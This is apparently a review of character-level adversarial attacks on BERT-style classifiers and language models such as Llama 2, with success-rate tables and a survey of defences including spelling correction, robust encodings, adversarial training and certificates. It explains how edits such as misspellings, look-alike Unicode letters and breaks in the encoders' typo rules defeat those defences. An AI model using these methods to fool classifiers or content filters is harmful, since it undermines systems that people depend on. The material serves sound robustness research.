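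Which target model is easiest to fool also varies. Across all twelve attacks, the average success rate was 66 percent against RoBERTa, 63 percent against BERT and 61 percent against XLNet. But RoBERTa was harder to fool than BERT in both of CWBA's tests on AG News. Small differences between these models probably depend more on the attack than on how robust each model is in general.

### Attacks that see only the label

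DeepWordBug, TextBugger and Charmer need the classifier's scores. *SEP-Attack* (2026) calls this the soft-label setting, and Belde and colleagues note that some researchers call it grey-box. Attacks in the hard-label setting can use only the predicted label.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues compared seven label-only attacks that all replace words. Each attack could use up to 1,000 queries per text and change at most 10 percent of the words, and the altered text had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. Against DistilBERT on AG News, success rates ranged from 9.8 percent for TextHacker to 32.5 percent for HQAAttack.

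Chen and colleagues' own method, OASIS, runs three of these attacks in a fixed order. If one fails, the next starts again from the original text with the remaining queries. They chose the sequence by searching on 100 film reviews for attacks that succeed on different texts. OASIS raised the success rate on AG News from 32.5 to 36.8 percent, but on SST-2 only from 43.8 to 44.8 percent.

Longer texts were easier targets in this comparison. OASIS succeeded on 61.2 percent of Yahoo questions and 75.1 percent of Yelp reviews, which average 151 and 133 words. A 10 percent limit allows 13 changed words in a 133-word review but only four in a 43-word AG News story. In Asthana and colleagues' test, however, attacks on long texts used up the available queries. Length can therefore make an attack easier or harder, depending on whether the tighter limit is on changed words or on queries.

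Guo and colleagues had reported a much higher label-only success rate of 90.7 percent. The texts they had optimized against GPT-2 cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 8.8 percent, with an average of 107 queries. But the texts had an average similarity of only 0.69 to the originals, so many would probably fail Chen and colleagues' check. Charmer's altered texts are less useful for label-only attacks because they succeed considerably less often on models other than the one Charmer attacked.

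*LBA* (2026), which studies label-only attacks with few queries, compares four attacks that use only labels with TextBugger and TextFooler, which can use the confidence scores. It uses the same method to produce the starting text for all the label-only attacks, so that a lucky start does not decide the comparison.

The character attack VIPER also needs no scores, but it substitutes characters at random and so cannot target the words that matter most. Results for word replacement are a poor guide to how well a targeted label-only character attack would work, because a misspelling affects a transformer's tokens differently from a synonym.

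## Do large language models make the same errors?

The attacks compared so far mostly targeted BERT and similar transformers trained to assign labels. A large language model is trained to predict the next token, but it can do the same classification tasks. In 2024, Charmer fooled one such model, Llama 2, about as often as it fooled BERT. More recent studies mostly measure how well newer models handle random typos, which is a much easier test.

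### Turning a language model into a classifier

To classify a film review, a program might put "Review:" before the text and "Is this review positive or negative? Answer:" after it. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program compares the probabilities of the label words:

score of a label = probability of its word, given (opening prompt + text + closing prompt)

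Suppose a language model is asked to classify a positive review and gives the token "positive" a probability of 0.60 and "negative" 0.25. The program ignores all other tokens, so it labels the review positive. Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, uses these probabilities in place of a classifier's scores. Its loss is the highest score for a wrong label minus the score for the correct one, here 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.31 for "positive" and 0.42 for "negative", the loss rises to 0.11 and the label becomes negative. Charmer edits only the review, not the prompt.

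This method needs access to the probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It also assumes that the model writes the label first, so it doesn't directly fit a model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

### Charmer against Llama 2

Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has seven billion parameters and is much slower to run than BERT. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore used the fast version of Charmer and narrowed its search further. They masked each token in turn to find the ones that affected the loss most, then tested only the slots in those tokens.

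The table compares the results with those for BERT. The QNLI task is to determine whether a sentence answers a question, and the RTE task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another. The attacks altered only one text in each pair.

| Dataset | Attack | Success on BERT | Success on Llama 2 | Edits on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Charmer, fast version | 100% | 95.47% | 2.55 |
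| SST-2 | DeepWordBug | 81.39% | 50.82% | 5.24 |
| SST-2 | TextBugger | 68.49% | 41.89% | 8.99 |
| QNLI | Charmer, fast version | 94.69% | 93.51% | 2.40 |
| QNLI | DeepWordBug | 71.57% | 49.93% | 3.86 |
| QNLI | TextBugger | 75.77% | 58.92% | 10.59 |
| RTE | Charmer, fast version | 89.55% | 97.10% | 1.68 |
| RTE | DeepWordBug | 65.67% | 50.97% | 2.67 |
| RTE | TextBugger | 74.13% | 79.61% | 7.76 |

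DeepWordBug's success rate was 15 to 31 percentage points lower on Llama 2 than on BERT, while Charmer's changed much less and rose on RTE. DeepWordBug misspells words at random, while Charmer searches for misspellings that cause errors. A plausible explanation is that many misspellings that caused errors in BERT didn't in Llama 2, but enough still did for a search to find them.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured edits and sentence similarity but not how readers labelled the altered texts, so some of the attacks counted as successes may have changed the correct label, for example by turning "not" into "now". Most of the altered texts probably kept their label, since each had only two or three edits. Llama 2 is now several generations old, so its results can't be assumed to apply to current models.

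### GPT-3 and altered words

An earlier paper, *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023), tested whether GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) could read 1,000 altered words from LEGIT that people had judged legible. Each prompt listed ten altered words with the originals of the first four, and GPT-3 had to supply the other six originals. An answer counted as correct if it had the same stem as the original, so "increase" would pass for "increases".

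The researchers also altered the same words with VIPER, using its description-based list of substitutes. GPT-3 recovered fewer words from the LEGIT versions than from the VIPER versions, and its accuracy fell as more letters were changed. LEGIT versions with few letters replaced were about as hard for GPT-3 as VIPER versions with every letter replaced.

This suggests that GPT-3 failed on words that people could read, but the comparison is indirect because LEGIT's workers never had to write the words down. The researchers also set the temperature to 1, so the model drew its answers at random according to their probabilities, and some of the errors may have been unlucky draws. A classifier also doesn't need to recover every word to label a text correctly.

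### What character noise changes inside a model

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) added noise to 300 Wikipedia passages and measured the effect on GPT-2. One kind of noise replaced characters at random, and another replaced them with characters from neighbouring keys. The table shows the negative log-likelihood of the tokens, which is higher when the model predicts them less well. It also shows how far the model's continuation differed from the one it wrote for the clean passage, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

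| Rate | Prediction loss, random characters | Prediction loss, keyboard typos | Changed output, random characters | Changed output, keyboard typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.92 | 3.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 6.10 | 5.91 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 7.21 | 7.19 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 6.73 | 6.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

A loss of 3.92 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2 percent per token, and a loss of 6.10 to about 0.2 percent. So a 5 percent chance of changing each character already has a large effect, though at that rate about 23 percent of five-letter words contain at least one error.

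Neither measure counts mistakes, because a good language model should find misspelled text surprising, and two different continuations can both be sensible. The loss even falls between 30 and 50 percent, although the text gets harder to read. This is probably because badly damaged words break into very short tokens, which are easier to guess one at a time.

Chan and colleagues also compared GPT-2's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token, between clean and noisy text. Random characters and keyboard typos changed the hidden states more than the other four kinds of noise, which included random tokens and shuffled word order. But misspellings can add tokens and shift the ones after them, so part of the measured change comes from comparing misaligned tokens.

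Training seems to reduce the effect of typos on hidden states. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave programming problems with and without typos to successive versions of OLMo-2-7B from its training on general text. They compared the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, which avoids most of the alignment problem. As training went on, typos shifted these states less in every layer they examined except the last, where the average shift grew. The last layer matters most for the label because it feeds the model's predictions. However, it differs from the layer before it only by a rescaling step, so the growth may partly reflect larger numbers rather than a greater effect of the typos.

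*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a simple classifier can detect typos in jamo, the letters that make up Korean syllable blocks, from the hidden states of two EXAONE models. Trained on three types of jamo typo and tested on a fourth, the classifier scored an average of 0.924 for the smaller model and 0.937 for the larger one, where 1 is perfect. The models therefore represent misspelled text differently from clean text. That alone doesn't mean they answer wrongly, since a model can encode a typo and still interpret the sentence correctly.

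### The same text in different tokens

Researchers separate the effect of tokenization from that of changed letters by keeping the text identical and splitting it into different tokens from the vocabulary. The next table shows how much of its normal performance each model lost in two studies. Zheng and colleagues used 20 mostly English benchmarks, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* covers six benchmarks in 27 languages.

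| Model | Test languages | Loss, random splits | Loss, one token per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 languages | 23.8% | 41.0% |

Llama 3.1 lost about twice as much in the multilingual test. The benchmarks differ, so language may not explain the whole gap. But the multilingual study also found that models were more sensitive in languages whose words the tokenizer normally splits into more pieces.

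Losses varied widely around these averages, depending on the task. With random splits, Qwen 2.5 lost 1.8 points on a set of hard science questions but 16.8 points on Winograd, where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. The two studies also had conflicting results on which kinds of task are most sensitive. Zheng and colleagues found that models did better when they wrote a short answer than when they picked from a list, while the multilingual study found the opposite.

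Much of the tolerance for unusual token splits comes from instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to answer requests. Zheng and colleagues tested models before and after this stage on text split into one token per character. Before instruction tuning, the models often understood the request but seemed to treat the odd tokens as misspellings and imitate them, with output such as "I aam glade tio hear". Afterward, they answered fluently. A model that has only learned to continue text may therefore respond to a typo with more typos instead of a classification label.

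Even an instruction-tuned model can give different answers to the same text when the text is split into tokens differently. Jain and colleagues sampled several splits of each problem and had the model always choose its most probable next token, so that only the split varied. With unusual splits, OLMo 2 solved some programming problems that it failed with the normal split, and failed others that it solved with the normal split. A small average loss in performance therefore doesn't mean that each answer is stable.

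### Random typos, model size and quantization

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. The typo rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words. Qwen's score on reading-comprehension questions fell from over 50 to about 45 at a typo rate of 10 percent. Its score on school mathematics fell from around 40 to around 27 at 70 percent. Typos had the least effect on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen's XNLI score barely changed at 10 percent, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points even at 70 percent.

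In the comparison by size, larger models lost a smaller share of their performance. At a typo rate of 10 percent, the three Gemma models lost 9.9, 5.7 and 3.7 percent, from smallest to largest. *LANTERN* (2026) finds that random typos lower accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but that larger models are not necessarily more robust. On MUSR, a test of reasoning about stories, Phi-4 had the largest drop, at 9.79 percent, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B improved slightly. A weak model that often guesses may have less accuracy to lose.

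Many people run language models compressed by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. An eight-billion-parameter model needs about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits instead of 16 gigabytes at 16 bits. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026) tested whether quantization makes models more sensitive to noise. They altered trivia questions in 15 ways, nine of them at the character level, and compared Llama-3-8B with five 4-bit versions.

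The compressed versions were about as accurate as the original, and for some it was easier to tell which answers were likely to be wrong. Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantization improves robustness to natural changes, but their accuracy results mainly show that 4-bit versions do no worse. They deliberately used non-adversarial changes. Quantization rounds a model's parameters, which shifts its scores slightly. This could stop some edits from causing errors and make other edits harmful, and random noise would rarely reveal either effect.

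### Why random typos don't reveal the worst case

If 1 in 500 of the possible single-character edits to a text flips a model's label, a random edit leaves the label correct 99.8 percent of the time. But a 40-character text with a 60-character alphabet has 4,941 possible edits. About ten of them flip the label, so an attacker who tries them all will find one.

If about 1 in 500 possible edits to each text in a test set of 1,000 caused an error, one random edit per text would produce about two errors. The model would score 99.8 percent on these random typos, but 0 percent if an exhaustive search chose the single edit to each text. Testing ten random edits per text would find a harmful one for only about 2 percent of the texts. A 95 percent chance of finding one for a given text would require about 1,500 random edits.

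If a model fails on a random typo that leaves the label clear, the model is vulnerable, because an attacker could have used the same typo. A high score on random typos, however, doesn't show that a model is safe.

Chan and colleagues picked token positions at random and replaced the tokens there either with random ones or with ones chosen, using the gradient, to make the text as hard as possible for the model to predict. The chosen tokens disrupted the output more in all six models, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen 2.5. Because the positions were the same, the number of changes can't explain the difference. The researchers replaced whole tokens and weren't trying to change a label, so the experiment supports the general point but doesn't measure a character attack.

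The results on sentence pairs are similar. Random typos barely affected Qwen on XNLI, while Charmer made Llama 2 misclassify 97.10 percent of the pairs in RTE, a related task, with fewer than two edits on average. The models differ, so these results don't show how well Charmer would work against Qwen.

### What about models released in 2026?

None of these studies ran a targeted character attack on a language model released in 2026, so they don't measure the worst case for those models. Belde and colleagues attacked the somewhat older Llama 3, but they replaced words with synonyms. The lack of tests is not evidence that the newest models are robust or that they are as weak as Llama 2.

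A model can handle random typos well and still be vulnerable to typos an attacker chooses. Suppose a newer model makes ten times fewer errors on random single edits, so that only 1 in 5,000 flips the label and its accuracy is 99.98 percent. If the harmful edits were scattered independently, about 63 percent of 40-character texts would still have at least one among their 4,941 possible edits. With two edits, an attacker could choose from more than ten million altered versions of each text.

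## Which defences hold up against character changes?

Correcting the spelling before the text reaches the classifier works fairly well against typos that follow certain rules, but it fails against an attacker who ignores those rules. Training the classifier on altered texts has held up better, though the gains are partial.

### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a word recognizer in front of the classifier. The recognizer is a small network that takes a sentence and outputs a correctly spelled word for each position. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, but not their order. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore produce the same input. So do "salt" and "slat", which the recognizer can distinguish only by using the rest of the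 sentence.

The recognizer has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and outputs "unknown" for anything else, so the system needs a fallback. Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks: keeping the word as written, passing it to a second recognizer with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing it with the neutral word "a". They compared these with After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker. The table shows BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences when an attacker picks the most damaging edits.

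| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, keep unknown words | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer, second recognizer for unknown words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer, replace unknown words with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

When a spelling corrector doesn't recognize a word, replacing it with "a" protects BERT best. This is less accurate, though, getting 10.6 percent of words wrong, compared with 6.9 percent when a second recognizer handles the unknown words. Pruthi and colleagues explain the better protection by sensitivity, their term for how many different outputs an attacker can produce. Each different output gives the attacker another chance to find one that BERT mislabels. Per 100 misspellings, BERT receives about 30 different inputs if the system keeps unknown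 words, 15 with the second recognizer and 11 with "a".

How much a defence reduces accuracy on unaltered text depends on the task. When BERT classified pairs of sentences as paraphrases or not, replacing unknown words with "a" cut this accuracy from 89 to 84 percent, because the system also replaced some correctly spelled names.

### Giving similar words the same code

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) groups words that share possible typos and gives each group a single code, rather than trying to recover the original word. For example, "aut" could be a typo of "at" or "aunt". If both words have the same code, the classifier receives the same input whichever one the writer meant.

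Putting every word in one group would make typos harmless, but it would also make the classifier useless. Jones and colleagues therefore balance two quantities. Stability is higher when typos of a word lead to fewer different codes, and fidelity is higher when different words keep different codes. Their program starts with 100,000 separate words and keeps merging groups for as long as this improves

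0.3 × fidelity + 0.7 × stability

Both quantities give more weight to common words. Merging two words reduces fidelity less if one of them is rare, because the classifier can treat their shared code as the common word and will usually be right. In the formula, the loss is 0.18 when the two words make up 90 and 10 percent of the pair's occurrences, and 0.5 when they are equally common.

The code for a group is the most common word in that group, so BERT can still use what it learned from ordinary text. A typo gets the code of the most common word it could have come from. If a string isn't a permitted typo of any known word, the program replaces it with a token that stands for a missing word.

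This lets researchers test every permitted attack. Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one typo in every word, which gives "the movie was miserable" about 432 million altered versions and the average SST-2 sentence about 10⁹⁷. But for 66 percent of SST-2 sentences, all the versions produce the same sequence of codes, so running the classifier once tests them all. Most of the other sentences have only a few possible sequences.

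BERT with these encodings kept an average accuracy of 71.3 percent across six tasks against every permitted attack. With the spelling corrector, average accuracy fell to 35.3 percent against a limited search, so its true worst case is probably lower. On unaltered text, however, the encodings reduced BERT's average accuracy from 86.2 to 76.1 percent and its SST-2 accuracy from 93.8 to 83.1 percent.

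### What happens when the attacker breaks the rules?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested both defences with Charmer on SST-2. They identified five rules that limited the attackers in the earlier tests:

1. Change each word at most once.
2. Leave the first character of a word alone.
3. Leave the last character alone.
4. Leave words of fewer than four characters alone.
5. Use only lowercase English letters.

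They attribute all five rules to both papers, but only Pruthi and colleagues use the fourth. Jones and colleagues give "thae" as a permitted typo of "the".

The table shows Charmer's success rate with all five rules, with each one removed in turn, and with none.

| Rules in force | Spelling correction | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| All but the short-word rule | 74.61% | 0.96% |
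| All but the one-change rule | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| All but the last-character rule | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| All but the first-character rule | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| All but the lowercase rule | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

With all five rules applied, the encodings work as claimed, while the spelling corrector offers limited protection. Charmer fooled undefended BERT 96.65 percent of the time under the same rules, so the corrector stopped only about a quarter of the attacks. Without the rules, the corrector may even have helped the attacker, since Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool BERT with the corrector and 1.47 to fool BERT alone.

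The encodings probably fail without the lowercase rule because the encoder replaces any string that isn't a permitted typo of a known word with the missing-word token. Changing "miserable" to "mis!rable", for example, can hide the most important word in a review from the classifier, although a person can still read it. Inserting a space can also break a word into strings that the encoder doesn't connect with the original.

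A developer could extend the encodings to cover more kinds of typo, but more words would then share typos. For example, if the first letter could change, "bad", "sad", "mad" and "had" would all share typos. The program would have to merge more words or accept less stability, and accuracy on unaltered text has already fallen by ten points.

The rules partly reflect how people read, since changes inside longer words usually interfere least with reading. But a reader doesn't need every word to label a review. Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't have people label the texts from this test, so some successful attacks may have changed the correct label. Such changes are unlikely to explain the rise in successful attacks from 0.96 to 98.09 percent, because there were so few edits per sentence.

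### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. During training, a program attacks the current model and then adjusts its parameters so that it labels the altered texts correctly. In principle, the aim is to

minimize the average over all texts of: the largest loss(x′, y) for any permitted x′

Finding the largest loss would require a perfect attack at every training step, so developers use a fast, imperfect one. In an early example, *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi and colleagues saved time by computing one gradient per story and replacing 20 percent of its characters at once. Training on the altered stories lowered the success rate of their full attack on AG News from 98.16 to 69.32 percent, while training on random replacements lowered it only to 95.63 percent.

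*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, also describes methods that build the perturbation into the training loss without adding altered texts to the training data. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried something similar by adding noise to the character embeddings, which lowered the attack's success rate to 87.43 percent. Training on altered texts worked better, perhaps because the noisy embeddings don't correspond to any spelling.

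HotFlip training slightly lowered the error rate on unaltered stories, from 8.27 to 7.65 percent. However, Ebrahimi and colleagues used only character replacements in both training and testing, so the result doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

Liu and colleagues trained BERT on a mix of original texts and texts altered by CWBA. On AG News, its accuracy under a new CWBA attack rose from 3.2 to 60.3 percent, and the attack needed 31.2 edits per story instead of 17.3. Accuracy under DeepWordBug also rose, from 23.7 to 57.9 percent. But Liu and colleagues don't report how well the trained model labels unaltered stories, so it is unknown whether the training made it less accurate on them. They also say the training texts came from ATIS and DBPedia, while the results are for ATIS and AG News, which is probably a slip.

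Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared training with Charmer to training with TextGrad, which replaces whole tokens. They trained BERT on SST-2 five times with each attack and averaged the results. They limited Charmer to one edit and used TextFooler to test the models against word replacement.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Charmer success, one edit | TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
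| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

Charmer training lowered accuracy on unaltered text by five points, but the model labelled about 69 percent of sentences correctly after the worst edit Charmer could find, compared with 33 percent for ordinary BERT. TextGrad training helped against word replacement, which Charmer training did not, but it made the model slightly more vulnerable to typos. A developer who wants protection against both would therefore need to train against both.

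Pruthi and colleagues had found that adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy after one edit only from 45.8 to 47.0 percent, because the model learned the altered training texts but not typos in new words. Dataset size may be one reason for the difference, since theirs had fewer than 9,000 reviews and SST-2 has about 67,000 training sentences. The way the attacks supplied training examples may be another. Pruthi and colleagues added a random selection of successful attacks in rounds, while the Charmer method searches for a damaging edit to each text as training proceeds.

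*Robustness in Both Domains* applied adversarial training to the image-and-text model CLIP. The training uses no labels and adjusts a copy of CLIP's text encoder to minimize

‖original encoder(x) − new encoder(x′)‖²

where x′ is the most damaging one-character edit that a quick search finds. Other systems that use CLIP can adopt the new encoder without further training, because its vectors stay close to the original ones.

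The researchers then used CLIP to sort AG News stories without training it on that task. In a version whose image encoder they had also made robust, training on edited text raised accuracy after one Charmer edit from 44.5 to 63.2 percent, while accuracy on unaltered stories barely changed, from 78.7 to 78.0 percent. Each training edit was chosen by trying 50 positions and then 50 characters. Training with one random edit per text instead raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, about half as much.

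Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because it requires attacking every batch of texts. Full Charmer took 118 seconds to attack 128 captions in a smaller version of CLIP, while the quick search took 3.2 seconds. Models trained with the two methods were almost equally robust, with accuracies under attack of 60.2 and 59.8 percent respectively.

None of these results guarantees that a defence will hold. In the HotFlip test, the model faced a stronger attack than the one used in training, and that attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the stories. The 20.34 percent for Charmer is for a single edit, and an attacker who can make ten has many more options.

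### Proving that no edit changes the label

A certificate is a proof that no text within k edits of the original gets a different label. Verified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate.

LipsLev, the 2025 method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues used to certify convolutional networks, relies on a Lipschitz constant, which here limits how much one edit can change the difference between two class scores. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) says a function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Multiplying the constants of a network's successive layers gives an upper limit on the whole network's constant.

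For a network that reads characters, LipsLev multiplies three numbers:

1. Embeddings: the largest change one edit can make. For a replacement, this is the greatest distance between any two character embeddings. For an insertion or deletion, it is the greatest length of any single embedding.
2. Convolution: the most that the next layer can magnify this change. The layer scans the text in overlapping windows of 5 or 10 characters, so one character affects several windows, and the method adds up its possible effects.
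3. Class scores: how strongly the last layer can turn the remaining change into a difference between the scores of two labels.

An insertion shifts every later character by one place. LipsLev therefore compares texts using a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors, which can leave a gap at the inserted character and match the rest. Comparing them position by position would make the rest of the text seem changed.

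Suppose the three numbers are 0.5, 1.6 and 2.5. Their product, 2, is the limit per edit. The number of edits that the proof covers is

certified radius = (score of correct label − score of other label) ÷ limit per edit, rounded down

A lead of 5 points therefore gives a radius of 2. With several wrong labels, LipsLev uses the smallest radius.

The limit for an ordinary network is far too large for this to work. On SST-2, a normally trained network was 87.2 percent accurate, but a single edit could in theory move its scores by 129 points, so LipsLev could not certify any sentence. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps the overall limit at 1 or below. This makes proofs possible but greatly restricts what the network can learn, and accuracy on SST-2 fell to 66.6 percent.

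On AG News, the best LipsLev network labelled 74.80 percent of unaltered stories correctly, compared with about 95 percent for BERT. The table shows how the LipsLev network's accuracy changes after one or two edits.

| Test | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under Charmer | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Verified by trying every edit | 62.07% | too slow |
| Verified by LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |

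Trying every possible single edit shows exactly which stories one edit can flip. LipsLev fails to certify about 23 percent of stories that no single edit can flip. Charmer missed about one vulnerable story in a thousand, so it is close to a perfect one-edit attack on this network. At two edits, the true figure lies between 13.93 and 46.47 percent.

LipsLev's limit is loose because it assumes the worst case in every layer at once, but the edit that moves the embeddings furthest is rarely the one that the next layer magnifies most. LipsLev is faster than trying every single edit, though, taking about 0.01 seconds per story instead of 29.

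The method doesn't extend easily to transformers. One edit can change how the tokenizer splits a word, and the proof would need to bound the effect of that change. Standard transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant, which the method needs to calculate its guarantee. A certificate covers even edits that reverse the meaning, which may partly explain why LipsLev certified fewer short texts than long ones.

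### Voting after random deletions

Another kind of certificate works with any classifier, including a transformer. The defence deletes characters from the text at random, classifies what is left, repeats this many times and outputs the most frequent label. A changed character has no effect in the rounds that delete it.

Let p be the probability of deleting each character and m the share of shortened texts that get the correct label. After r replacements, the chance that all the changed characters disappear is pʳ. What remains in those cases could equally have come from the original text, so

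share of correct votes after r edits ≥ pʳ − (1 − m)

The label is safe if the limit is more than one half. With p = 0.9 and m = 0.98, the limit is 0.51 after six edits and 0.46 after seven, so the certificate covers six edits. Insertions and deletions are no worse for the defender than replacements.

The program has to delete more than half of the characters to prove anything with this formula, because if p is 0.5 or less, the limit can't exceed one half after even one edit. At a deletion rate of 90 percent, the phrase "money managers are growing more pessimistic" keeps about four of its 43 characters. A classifier may still recognize the topic of a long article from what is left, but probably not the sentiment of a short sentence. The 2025 method AdaptDel adapts the deletion rate to the input, because a single rate doesn't suit texts of very different lengths.

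Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that this kind of guarantee is only probabilistic and takes many runs of the classifier. The program estimates m from a sample. For instance, if all of 1,000 shortened texts get the correct label, m is at least 99.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. LipsLev needs only one run and its proof is certain, but the method covers only a simple type of network. Its developers didn't compare it with random deletion on the same data, so it isn't clear which method certifies more texts.

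### Cleaning up Unicode

Many look-alike attacks use characters that a program can convert back before the classifier receives the text. Unicode's standard normalization turns decorative letters, such as the bold ones meant for mathematics, into ordinary ones. Other simple steps remove accents and invisible characters. The tokenizer for the lowercase version of BERT already strips accents, so it turns "přôfêssoř" back into "professor".

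Normalization does not change the Cyrillic "х" because it is a real letter in another alphabet. A defence can detect it with a table of look-alikes, such as the one the Unicode Consortium publishes, or by checking for words that mix alphabets. The wide range of substitutes in LEGIT suggests that no table covers everything a reader might accept as a letter.

Removing accents, deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters take almost no computation, but they can damage legitimate text. Without its two dots, the German "schön" (beautiful) becomes "schon" (already), which could matter in a film review. The standard spelling of many Persian words includes an invisible character, and some emoji depend on one too. Converting every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter would garble Russian, so the conversion should apply only to words that otherwise use the Latin alphabet.

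Unicode cleaning does not correct misspellings made with ordinary characters. "Bosfon" contains only English letters, and the zero in "econ0my" is a normal digit. A rule that turned every zero into an "o" would also corrupt the number in "3,000 workers". Charmer takes its characters from the dataset and mostly inserts punctuation and symbols, so Unicode cleaning would probably stop few of its edits.

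### Reading characters, bytes or images

Pruthi and colleagues found that a model reading single characters was more vulnerable to character changes than one reading whole words, although reading characters or bytes directly might be expected to help if typos do harm by changing the tokens. They gave the same type of small network either whole words or single characters, and attacked both versions and BERT with the same edits.

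| Model | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network reading words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Network reading characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

The difference again comes from how many different inputs an attacker can produce. The word-based network turns almost every misspelling into the same unknown word, while the character-based network receives a new input each time. These were small networks from 2019, and large models that read bytes, such as ByT5, may do better. But reading characters is not a defence by itself, and HotFlip's 98.16 percent success rate was also against a character-based network.

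Reading characters instead of tokens also takes more computation. Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *See the Text* that it makes the input much longer. If a token covers four characters on average, a model that reads characters has four times as many positions to process. A standard transformer compares every position with every other, so it makes about 16 times as many comparisons.

Xing and colleagues instead propose SeeTok, which draws the text as an image in a small font. The part of the model that normally processes pictures converts the image into vectors for the language model. The researchers then briefly train the model to follow instructions given as images.

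This reduced computation by 70.5 percent on trivia questions, where SeeTok needed 4.43 times fewer input units than ordinary tokenization. Its average score over five tasks was 37.77, about the same as the 37.32 of the original model reading text. However, a large gain on one task offset losses elsewhere. The score on SST-5, a film-review task with five levels of sentiment, rose from 28.80 to 44.40, while the average on the other four tasks fell from 39.4 to 36.1. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the score dropped from 61.91 to 52.52.

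Rendering the text as an image removes some attacks completely, because invisible characters don't appear in the image and a Cyrillic "х" normally produces the same pixels as a Latin "x". Xing and colleagues also report that typos and visual noise lowered SeeTok's performance much less than the token-based model's. But they describe these changes as noise, and testing with noise is weaker than searching for the most damaging edit.

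Image models are also vulnerable to small changes in their input. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, changes of less than one percent in pixel brightness cut an undefended CLIP model's accuracy on photographs from 76.4 percent to zero. An attacker who can only edit the text can't adjust individual pixels so finely, but every visible misspelling still produces a different image, so the attacker can search for misspellings that fool the model, as with any other model.
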